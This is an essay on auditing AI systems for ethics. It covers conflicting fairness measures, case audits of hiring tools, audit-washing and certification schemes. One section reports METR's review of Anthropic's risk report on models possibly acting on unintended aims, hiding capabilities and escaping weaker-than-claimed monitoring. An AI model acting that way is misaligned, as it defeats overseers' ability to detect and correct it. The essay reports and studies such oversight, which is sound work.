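| Fewer unqualified people from B | 450, 225 | 0.50 | 20%, 20% | 10%, 3% | 89%, 89% |
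| Lower cut-off score for B | 450, 360 | 0.80 | 20%, 10% | 10%, 18% | 89%, 63% |
| Perfect prediction | 500, 250 | 0.50 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

In the second version, a recommendation means the same for both groups, but the impact ratio gets worse. The third version narrowly passes the four-fifths rule but has unequal error rates and a bigger gap among the people selected. It also holds the two groups to different standards, which some people would consider unfair in itself.

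Even a tool that never made a mistake would fail the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.50, because the rule doesn't consider who is qualified. That is not necessarily a defect in the rule, since Group B may have had worse schools, or the employer's idea of "qualified" may undervalue its members' experience. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the tool, in the employer's requirements or in what happened to the applicants years earlier.

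### Why the measures conflict

A cleverer developer could not have avoided this conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered tools that give each person a probability, such as a 70% chance of being qualified. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 70%, 70% are in fact qualified, and likewise for every other score.
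- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group is qualified. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human judges. They also proved that a tool can come very close to meeting all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal.

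Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for tools that sort people into two classes, such as selected and rejected. It follows from simple counting. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified. Let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of selected people who are qualified. In any group,

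FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and one third for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rate in B must be a third of the rate in A, as in the second version of the tool, where the rates are 3.3% and 10%. So when base rates differ, an imperfect tool that selects any qualified people can't have the same PPV, false positive rate and FNR in both groups.

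Chouldechova's own case was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, but they had in effect audited the same product against different criteria. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended within two years. With rates that far apart, COMPAS could not have met both criteria.

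The theorems have limits that matter for auditing, since an auditor rarely insists on exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models have roughly equal FNR, FPR and PPV, even when base rates differ moderately. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, also included selection rates. They developed a method that adjusts a model's outputs to meet all the criteria as closely as possible, and in their experiments the model lost little performance.

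*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that the smallest possible violation for a calibrated score is the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. In the hiring example, the base rates differ by 25 percentage points. If the scores were off by 20 points on average, the average scores of qualified people in the two groups, or of unqualified people, would differ by at least 5 points (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05). Many auditors could accept that. However, *The Pokémon Theorem* also proves that if the tool is calibrated, the two groups' overall average scores must differ by the full 25 points. Selection rates don't have to differ by the same amount, but a criterion based on equal treatment of the groups overall will be much harder to combine with calibration.

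Two papers offer other ways around the theorems. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) has the tool produce both scores and decisions based on them, and requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPV can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. Chouldechova's equation implies that, for an imperfect tool, this works only if those changes make the groups' base rates equal. An auditor who tests a tool on last year's applicants has to use the base rates those applicants had.

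The results show that whoever writes a standard has to decide which measures count and how large a gap to accept. They also show that in some cases no imperfect tool could meet strict limits on every measure, but they don't prove that fair AI is impossible.

### Whether a general standard is possible

When fairness measures conflict, a standard has to rank them, and mathematics cannot determine the ranking. It depends on how bad one thinks it is to reject a qualified person, select an unqualified one or leave a group under-represented. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. This is the starting point of the argument from value pluralism, the view that reasonable people can hold different values or weigh them differently. Because reasonable people disagree about how to rank the measures, a general standard would either impose some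 people's values on everyone else or be too vague for an auditor to apply.

Morley and colleagues accept much of this. They write that there is no one way to be ethical, and that the best choice depends on context. Leaving race out of the data may make a credit-scoring system less discriminatory, but a medical system may need the same information to avoid harming patients. Putting justice for the whole population above individual autonomy may be right when protecting public health, but could be highly unethical elsewhere.

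The premises are plausible, but the conclusion is too strong. Reasonable people also disagree about how fast cars should go, yet police can enforce speed limits. Disagreement means that people will dispute a standard, and that many may consider a product unethical even if it complies. An auditor can still determine that a score of 0.61 falls below a threshold of 0.8. The argument does rule out a measure and threshold that everyone ought to accept for every AI system.

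One reply is to write a separate standard for each use. The choice of measure already varies by use. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where laws may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime, where courts would have to rate equal shares of each group as high risk whatever its members do. A narrower standard also has a narrower set of readers, so it is easier to establish what they need to know. Still, COMPAS has one main purpose, and its critics and defenders could not agree on a measure. A standard for a single use reduces the disagreement, but someone with authority still has to settle the rest.

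Another reply is that people who disagree about the ideal may agree on what is intolerable. Morley and colleagues see ethics frameworks as guardrails that keep developers from doing what society finds unacceptable but don't tell them what to do in every case. ProPublica and Northpointe would presumably both have rejected a tool that added points to a defendant's score because the defendant was Black. An auditor can check for prohibited practices like this one, and banning a particular input doesn't require ranking the measures. Limits on outcomes are harder to set because someone still has to choose the number. The work on tolerances helps here, since a tool that can't satisfy several exact equalities at once may still be able to stay within several generous limits. The third version of the hiring tool, for example, meets the four-fifths rule and keeps both differences in error rates to 10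 points or less. But minimum rules identify only the worst products, so a company that passed could say it had done nothing prohibited but couldn't claim on that basis that its product was ethical.

Finally, people who can't agree on an answer may agree on how to reach one. Morley and colleagues recommend an approach inspired by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which all sides discuss the question openly until they reach a decision acceptable to everyone. An auditor could check whom the company invited, what those people objected to and how the company responded. This fits the accountants' rules, since the IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the report's readers helped to choose the criteria. For a hiring tool, those readers could include applicants, who would probably care more than the employer about wrongful rejections.

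A procedure also has weaknesses. The discussion may never produce a decision that everyone accepts. The company may control who is invited, or it may consult widely and then adopt the measure it wanted from the start. An auditor who examined only the procedure might approve a tool that does serious harm. The procedure is more useful as a way to choose a measure and a threshold, which the company publishes before anyone tests the product. The auditor can then check both the choice and the result, and people who would have chosen differently can see what they disagree with.

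## What an auditor can check without an agreed standard

An auditor can start work before anyone settles the dispute over fairness measures, as long as there is something definite to compare the evidence with. Five kinds of benchmark already exist: the company's own commitments, its processes and records, its specific claims about a product, existing law, and the effects on the people concerned. A product can do well against one of these and badly against another.

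### The company's own commitments

The auditor collects the promises a company has made, works out what would count as keeping each one, and looks for evidence of what the company did. The best evidence is a document that staff wrote before they knew an auditor would read it.

How much an auditor can check against a company's promises depends on how they are worded. AstraZeneca published its principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020 and then broke each one into more concrete commitments, which Mökander and Floridi reproduce in their study of the company's audit. One was to be open about the strengths and limitations of its AI systems. An auditor can check whether a document stating a system's limitations exists. Another was to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". A team could keep this promise by looking for inclusive data, even if it found none. AstraZeneca also committed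 to treating people fairly in the "outcome distribution" of its systems, but checking that requires a measure of fairness, and people disagree about which one to use.

People can disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold, even though a threshold looks more definite. The frontier AI developer Anthropic has a safety policy with an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the company's models with that threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A company can therefore be right about the risk and still be wrong about whether it has reached its own threshold.

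Companies also revise their promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. An auditor has to record which version applied when, and readers may want to know whether the company changed the promise because it was about to break it.

A favourable result shows that the company kept its word. Whether the promises were worth making is a separate question.

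### AstraZeneca's processes and records

A process auditor interviews staff and reads sample documents to find out who makes decisions about AI and whether people follow the company's rules. AstraZeneca had an audit of this kind in the last quarter of 2021.

AstraZeneca had prepared for the audit. Besides the compliance document that spelled out the principles, the company wrote an online playbook for developers, created a board to review high-risk uses of AI and set up an internal consultancy to advise project teams. It then hired a professional services firm, which Mökander and Floridi can't name because of a confidentiality agreement. The firm examined governance across the company and looked in more depth at selected projects that built or used AI. It did not review source code, datasets or model outputs. One employee didn't see what all the questions about assumptions and documentation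 had to do with AI.

Over 12 months of observation, Mökander and Floridi joined weekly meetings, including those in which the auditors questioned staff. They also read working documents and interviewed 18 people involved in the audit for one to two hours each. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship and acknowledge that researchers in this position may feel pressure to report what the company wants to hear. Their findings are not especially flattering, though, and most concern problems common to large companies.

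People at AstraZeneca could not agree on what the audit should cover. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years, and one manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics. The company worked around the disagreement by listing examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis.

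The examples helped developers, but they were not an inventory of AstraZeneca's AI systems. Without one, the auditors depended on the company to choose the projects for the in-depth reviews. A company could use that choice to steer auditors towards its best work, and the report would look much the same, though Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that AstraZeneca did this.

AstraZeneca was also decentralised and let each business area develop its own governance as long as it fitted the principles, so the auditors had to verify the same objective in different ways. Research staff often worked with patient data and thought of risk as risk to patients, while commercial staff usually thought of financial or contractual risk. Even during the audit, some parts of the company did not know the compliance document existed.

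Systems from outside vendors were harder to check. AstraZeneca's rules called for robust and inclusive training data, and the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned theirs. Neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully answer that question for vendors' systems. One employee had tried and failed to get the training data for one system, and told the auditors to ask the external partner. If a company holds only its own developers to a rule like this, teams may hand the most sensitive projects to outsiders.

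The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, although Mökander and Floridi describe it as relatively light-touch. Some of the benefit came before it started, because managers who knew auditors were coming discussed the principles with their teams and built procedures to show they followed them. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, rather than using yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi thought the best moments came when the auditors and the company's experts argued about how to measure a model's properties.

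The audit was meant for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, not the public. Mökander and Floridi observed how it went but did not measure its effect on any AI system. They conclude that a process audit can verify claims about a company's quality management, but not claims about the effects a self-learning system may have over time.

### Three levels for language models

AstraZeneca's trouble with suppliers is the normal situation for products built on large language models. One company trains the model, and many others adapt it for purposes that the first may never have considered. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, proposed to divide the work into three kinds of audit:

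- A governance audit examines the provider, meaning the company that designs and distributes the model.
- A model audit examines the model itself after its initial training and before its release.
- An application audit examines a product that someone has built on the model.

Suppose a startup builds a hiring assistant on another company's model. Governance auditors would ask the model's provider how it selects training data and who can stop a release. Model auditors would test the model for stereotypes, false statements and leaks of personal information. Application auditors would examine how the assistant treats applicants for real jobs.

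Audits at each level are supposed to inform those at the others. If the model audit found that the model rated writing in some dialects less favourably, the application auditors would know to test cover letters in those dialects. If the application auditors discovered a problem that the model auditors had missed, the provider could add a test for it before the next release. Mökander and colleagues argue that no level is enough alone. A model's risks are difficult to assess without knowing how people will use it, and an auditor who sees only the finished product may be unable to trace a fault to its source.

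This division of labour makes sense because it would let an auditor check a general-purpose model without a single definition of ethical behaviour for every use. But the proposal deliberately leaves out who should conduct the audits and how to make companies act on the results, and AstraZeneca's experience suggests those may be the hard parts. AstraZeneca, a large drug company, could not get training data from its own partner, and a startup's auditor would have even less leverage over the provider of a major language model.

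### Specific claims and the pymetrics audit

A company's claims about its product are the easiest benchmark to use when they are precise. The company pymetrics scored applicants' fit for a role by comparing their results in games with those of an employer's top performers. It made two fairness promises based on US civil rights law. It would not treat applicants differently because of their race or sex, so its models would not use such attributes. It would also avoid large differences in outcomes between groups, as measured by the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company used the minimum bias ratio, which is the impact ratio of the least-selected group.

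Wilson defines an algorithm audit by two questions, which he sets out in *Algorithm Audits*. Does the system do what its maker says it does, and does it contain hidden problems that may lead to unfairness? For pymetrics, the team turned these into five narrower questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Do the models use demographic data as an input?
3. Could someone get round the bias checks, by accident or on purpose?
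4. Are there safeguards against human error?
5. Are the assumptions behind the procedure sound?

The third and fourth questions matter because correct code is little use if an employee can release a model without running it.

Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University and supplied the information the team asked for. It could also correct problems before the team published. The tool passed, and pymetrics kept using it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountability done well, although the only penalty for failing would have been bad publicity.

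The result is credible because the claims were narrow and the team could read the code meant to implement them. But it leaves many questions unanswered, including whether the program can identify good applicants. With enough applicants, a program that picked at random would also pass the four-fifths rule. If it selected about half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women, the ratio of the two selection rates would be close to 1, but the employer would have learned nothing about any of the applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality": an AI that screens résumés may look unbiased because it is bad at the task.

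The data can mislead an auditor too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes research by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination, in which classifiers looked unbiased on the usual measures. The test data contained biased hiring decisions, which the measures treated as correct answers. Once the researchers corrected for that bias, a gap of 10 percentage points remained. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) ask auditors to also examine the assumptions that justify using a hiring tool at all. Pymetrics, for example, assumes that games can identify people who will do a job well. An employer should want to know whether that is true before asking whether the games are fair.

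### When the conclusion is right and the grounds are weak

It's much harder to audit a claim that a frontier model is safe, because no single test could settle it. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic divided the argument into eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low.

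Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

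The reason the risk is low is more informative than a pass or a fail. If the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion may not hold for the next model, whereas it may hold for longer if the safeguards work. An auditor who reported only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have left out this reason, which matters most to anyone planning ahead.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR said in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. An auditor can reach this kind of finding without knowing how large the risk is, by checking whether the evidence would be different if the claim were false.

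### Existing law

Law has an advantage as a benchmark because the company doesn't write it. The auditor identifies the provisions that apply, works out what each one requires, and compares that with the company's documents, settings and results. The ICO's auditors did this for recruitment tools under UK data protection law. Some duties, such as telling applicants how a company uses their information, are specific enough that an auditor can check compliance from documents alone.

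Discrimination law is harder to check against because its tests differ between countries. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a study of automated hiring from a UK perspective, describes audit-AI, a free program released by Pymetrics that checks models against the US guidelines on employee selection. A British employer could run the program and get a selection-rate ratio of 0.85, which passes the US four-fifths rule. UK equality law has no such rule, so a tribunal would ask whether the tool put a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer could justify using it.

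The ratio doesn't determine whether a tool is lawful in the United States either. The guidelines use four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A gap too small to breach it can still be evidence of discrimination if it is statistically and practically significant, and an employer can defend a larger gap by showing that the test relates to the job. The auditor can report the ratio with confidence, but only a court can finally decide the legal question.

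A legal benchmark also omits ethical problems that the law doesn't cover. An auditor who used only this benchmark would have nothing to report about a tool that was lawful but humiliating to use, or one that lawfully rejected good applicants of every race equally often.

### HireVue and the effects on people

The remaining approach starts with the people the system affects. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, uses a table it calls an ethical matrix. Each row is a group with a stake in the system, and each column is a possible concern. For each cell, the auditor assesses how serious the concern is for that group, then marks the most serious ones for investigation.

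For software that interviews job applicants, the rows of the matrix might be employers, applicants in general, applicants with strong accents and autistic applicants. The columns might be accuracy, bias and privacy. An employer may worry about accuracy because the software could recommend poor workers. An applicant with a strong accent may worry that the software won't understand her answers. An auditor who looked only at average accuracy could miss the applicant's problem. The matrix lists the two concerns separately, even before anyone has chosen a fairness measure.

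However, someone still has to decide which groups get a row and what makes a cell serious. ORCAA involves people from inside and outside the company in these decisions. This helps if the outsiders include people the software might harm, and if they can disagree with the client without consequences.

HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments to employers, commissioned ORCAA to audit some of its products. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported a concern raised by the audit that some groups of candidates may be less comfortable than others with a machine assessing their interview, so all of HireVue's data may contain hidden selection bias. A comparison of scores could easily miss this. The company was also learning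 that minority candidates might need more encouragement from the software to keep going. ORCAA recommended that HireVue tell candidates more about what the interview would involve and how the software would screen their answers.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups start an interview, and 90 from the first group and 60 from the second finish it. The software then selects half of those who finished in each group, which is 45 people from the first and 30 from the second. Among people who finished, the selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. Among people who started, the selection rates are 45% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the process fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor who had only the scores of completed interviews could not detect this disparity.

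To establish a system's effects, an auditor needs records of everyone who entered the process, results by group, and accounts from the people affected. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the software caused a difference between groups. A favourable result covers only the groups and harms that the audit included.

### How HireVue publicised the result

On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that the audit had found that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." The announcement itself inserted the company's name in square brackets, which makes the sentence read like a verdict on HireVue's assessments in general. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, a report by SHRM, the American association for human resources managers, pointed out that ORCAA had examined one representative use case.

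HireVue announced at the same time that it would stop using facial analysis, the feature that had drawn the most criticism. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the audit report, wrote in the magazine *Fast Company* that HireVue had mischaracterised the audit. He said that it had not examined facial analysis and did not support the conclusion that all of the company's assessments were unbiased.

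HireVue's blog post *Industry leadership* did disclose that the team had audited "a representative pre-built assessment". But a reader who saw only the announcement would have thought ORCAA had checked much more than that. The quoted verdict is also narrower than it sounds, since whether an assessment works "as advertised" depends on what the company has advertised.

### The company that promises little

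Relying on a company's own commitments can produce perverse results. For example, one firm that sells hiring tools might promise only to calculate its impact ratio every year, and do so, with a ratio of 0.62. Another might promise a ratio of at least 0.95 and achieve 0.91. Audited against their own commitments, the first firm would pass and the second would fail, although the second has a much smaller gap between groups. An employer who wanted a small gap and saw only the verdicts would choose the wrong tool. The second firm would also have a reason to promise less next time.

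The failure matters because the second firm told its customers something false, and they may have relied on it. An audit of commitments is a reasonable test of whether a company tells the truth about itself, but it is a mistake to treat it as a ranking of how ethical the products are.

Requiring companies to publish their promises helps only if someone compares them. A firm with weak commitments might be embarrassed next to a more ambitious competitor, but not if customers just see two reports with the same stamp. Printing the result beside the promise would help more. Customers who read "promised 0.95, achieved 0.91" in one report and "promised to calculate a ratio, result 0.62" in the other would have little doubt about which tool has the smaller gap.

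Other benchmarks can also partly make up for a weak promise. The first firm's ratio would fail the four-fifths rule whatever the firm had promised, and an auditor who studied effects would want to know why so few people from one group got through. A promise only to calculate a number would fail the accountants' test of relevance, because it would not help an employer find out whether the tool disadvantaged anyone.

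### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence allows. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, can give false assurance. On this view, an auditor working without an agreed standard may do more harm than good, because customers and regulators may stop asking questions once a company can say it has been audited.

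The concern is realistic. The auditing firm BABL AI later audited pymetrics' assessments for bias, comparing results by sex, race and combinations of the two. A public summary by Harver, which now owns the product, reports that candidates from these groups have nearly equal chances of advancing. Such an audit can support that finding. But the summary adds that the findings ensure "that our tools are fair and unbiased", a claim that also covers age, disability and everything else the audit didn't compare. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) similarly says that the company routinely has third-party audits to "ensure" that its tools meet professional and regulatory standards. An audit can't ensure that, although it may find out whether the tools met those standards at the time of the audit.

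Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined the early audits of hiring tools and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own. That seems right, but narrow audits can still be useful. Wilson's team established something about pymetrics' code that no employer could have checked alone. The finding becomes misleading only when someone claims more than it shows, and readers can catch this if the auditor has published the scope, the benchmark and the omissions. For example, ORCAA's report limits its subject to pre-built assessments in its first sentence, so anyone who compared it with HireVue's announcement could see the difference in scope.

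Publishing the evidence would also help. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she favors having outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers could then form their own view and tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She accepts that companies will insist on some redactions.

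Those redactions can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can't check the missing evidence, but they can see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

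Stating an audit's scope in the report does less to counter audit-washing among people who never open the report. Far more people will read a sentence in a press release than a page on scope, and a job applicant may see neither. An auditor could address part of this problem in the contract by requiring the client to state the scope whenever it quotes the result and by keeping the right to correct the client in public.

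## Published standards and what a certificate proves

A company can also seek certification against a published standard. At least some of the criteria then come from the standard rather than the company, and customers can compare the company with others that hold the same certificate. What the certificate proves depends on whether the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, what properties a product has, or how auditors work.

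At a company that sells hiring software, a management standard covers whether someone is responsible for assessing the risk of discrimination. A product standard covers whether the software discriminates. A standard for auditors covers whether the auditors were competent and had nothing to gain from the result. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a new European standard on the competence that professional AI ethicists need.

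### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. An organisation that follows it adopts a policy and objectives for AI, assesses the risks, gives people responsibility for them, and checks whether its measures work. An annex has 38 controls on topics such as impact assessments, the origin and quality of data, and AI from suppliers, according to State of AI (2026), an online guide for buyers. The organisation can leave out controls it doesn't need if it records why.

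A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the firms that issue the certificates. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) cites the new market as one reason for specific rules on auditors' competence. ISO published the standard in July 2025, eight months after AWS announced its first certificate, so the earliest certifiers worked without it.

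The contents list of ISO/IEC (2025) follows the course of a certification. Together with the general standard, it would work roughly like this for a company with 60 employees that sells hiring software:

1. The company tells the certifier which activities and AI systems the certificate should cover. The certifier checks itself for conflicts of interest, calculates how many days the audit needs, and picks auditors with the right technical knowledge.
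2. The auditors read the company's policy, risk assessment and list of controls, and decide whether it is ready for the main audit.
3. In the main audit, they interview staff and sample records. If the company's rules require a manager to approve each new model, the auditors pick several models and look for the approvals.
4. The company has to correct serious failures before it can get the certificate. For minor ones, a credible plan is enough.
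5. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. The auditors return at least once a year to check a part of the system, and the company needs a full re-certification after three years. In the meantime the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope.

This procedure is in some ways stricter than the audits of pymetrics and HireVue. Neither company had to let the auditors back in a year later to keep its result. But in all six steps the auditors examine how the company runs itself.

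### A certified company with an unfair product

Suppose the company's tool recommends 40% of applicants under 40 and 22% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.55. The company's procedures require an impact assessment before release, and the assessment finds the gap. The head of product decides employers can deal with the gap by lowering the cut-off score. She accepts the risk, signs the form and schedules a review for the following year.

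The certifier's auditors happen to sample this release. They find an assessment, a decision by the authorised person, a reason and a review date. The company did what its procedures require, so it can keep its certificate and go on selling the tool, even though an older applicant has the same poor chance as before.

The result might be different if the company had set itself the objective of a ratio of at least 0.8, because the auditors could then report that it had ignored its own target. A strict auditor might also question a risk assessment method that allows a ratio of 0.55. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio, so the result depends largely on the company's chosen objectives, as in an audit of its own commitments.

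The certificate is still useful. Without the procedure, the company might never have measured the gap. There is now also a signed form showing that a manager knew about the gap, which would interest a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. From the certificate, an employer can reasonably conclude that the company has a working process for finding and handling such problems, but should still ask for the ratio.

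### Schemes that look at the product

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs a programme called CertifAIEd that assesses products for accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias. An assessor trained by IEEE works out how the product could harm people and which ethical criteria apply, then collects evidence from the company. A separate certifier reviews the assessor's work before the product gets the mark. This is closer to an ethical audit than ISO/IEC 42001 is, and the owner of the tool with the 0.55 ratio would at least have to defend that ratio to someone looking for bias. However, the programme sets no single threshold that every product must meet, so two products with the mark could have quite different gaps between groups.

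The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance. It organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, and NIST does not certify organisations against the framework. A company can therefore say it follows the framework without having passed any assessment, although an auditor could use the framework to decide what to look for.

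AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as handling refunds with little supervision. It has more than 50 safeguards in six areas, with third-party tests every quarter and a certificate that lasts a year, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. The consortium also includes Salesforce and JP Morgan. The software quality site arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company, AIUC, which also decides who may audit against the standard. Schellman (2026), an American assessment firm, announced in February 2026 that it was the first auditor AIUC had approved.

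In the autumn of 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, began to offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2 examinations, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A clean SOC 2 report on a company that sells an AI agent would show that its controls over customer data are sound, but not how the agent behaves when a customer tries to trick it. AIUC-1 tests cover that kind of behavior. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the combination a promising step, though her firm sells this kind of work.

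| Scheme | Who wrote it | What the assessor examines | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC committees | How the organisation manages AI | The organisation must meet the management requirements, but there is no minimum result for a product |
| CertifAIEd | IEEE | A product, on ethical criteria | The product must satisfy the criteria that apply to it, with no common figure for fairness |
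| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Nothing, unless an organisation arranges its own review | None |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with a consortium of businesses | An AI agent and its safeguards, with repeated technical tests | The agent must meet testable requirements |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | A service company's controls | None as such; the accountant gives an opinion, which may be unfavourable |

An employer worried about discrimination would benefit most from CertifAIEd, while one worried about leaks of applicants' data might prefer AIUC-1 with SOC 2. None of these schemes guarantees that a tool meets even the four-fifths rule.

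### The EU's route for high-risk systems

In the European Union, following a standard can also help a company show that it complies with the law. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, biometric identification and law enforcement, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. These requirements include data quality, human oversight and accuracy. They are broad, so the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that fill in the details.

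The European Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard is then "harmonised", and a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. A provider may comply in another way but must then demonstrate its compliance itself.

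This doesn't mean that an outsider checks the system. Under European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments, the assessor depends on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, essential services, law enforcement and the other listed uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has applied harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
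| Biometric systems for which standards are missing, or whose provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then monitors the provider afterwards. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

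A provider that assesses its own system checks many of the same things. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify its own quality management and examine its own documentation to decide whether the system complies. A hiring tool, the standard example in the debate about ethical audits, can therefore be sold in the EU as a high-risk system without an outside audit. Supervisory authorities can investigate it later. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

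A provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is a reasonable compromise, since nobody could repeat the assessment after every update, but it makes the provider's original description of future changes very important.

### Where the European standards stand

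The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 the two organisations decided to speed up the process. If the national members support a draft at the consultation stage, the organisations skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary.

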